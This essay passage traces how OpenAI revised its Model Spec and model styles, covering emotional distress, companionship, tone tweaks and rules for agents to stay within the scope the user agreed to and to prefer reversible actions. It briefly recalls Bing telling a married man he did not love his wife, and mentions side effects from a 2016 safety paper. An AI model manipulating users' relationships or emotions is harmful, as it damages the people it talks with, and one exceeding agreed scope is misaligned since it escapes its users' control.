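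In October, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of emotional distress, with guidance from mental health experts. Later that month, it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and told models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false and potentially harmful ideas. It also added a section on users who treat the assistant as a companion, which discourages language that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on it.

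These additions support the open-ended view better than anything from the winter of 2022 to 2023. Writing them required knowing how people use a chatbot over months, which a short test would not show. But the general danger had already appeared in February 2023, 32 months before OpenAI published the section on companionship, when Bing told a married man that he did not love his wife. Microsoft responded by blocking the subject. OpenAI's later rule is more demanding, because the model has to keep talking about closeness and loneliness without encouraging dependence.

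Other changes were mostly matters of taste. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI updated the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. On 10 February it updated the model to make its tone more measured and grounded. In March it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's needless caveats, and then its use of teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers less long-winded and less dependent on bullet points.

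In total, OpenAI adjusted style five times in 126 days, across three models. It named no public incident behind any of the adjustments, but it said that the first March update directly reflected user feedback on problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". This work may well never end, because tastes differ and each new model has new quirks. But the updates show only that OpenAI keeps adjusting its defaults, not that nobody can know in advance what those defaults should be.

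New abilities create a greater need for rules. After releasing ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI told models to stay within the scope of action the user had agreed to, including any limit on costs. It also told them to prefer reversible steps and to disclose irreversible ones. These rules would have had little use in 2022, when ChatGPT could only produce text. In the terms of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, OpenAI had added to the list of actions that the contract had to cover, and the contract would have had to cover them even if no user had ever published an embarrassing screenshot.

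"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used the example of a robot that knocks over a vase to describe the problem of side effects. OpenAI told its models to control their side effects nine years later.
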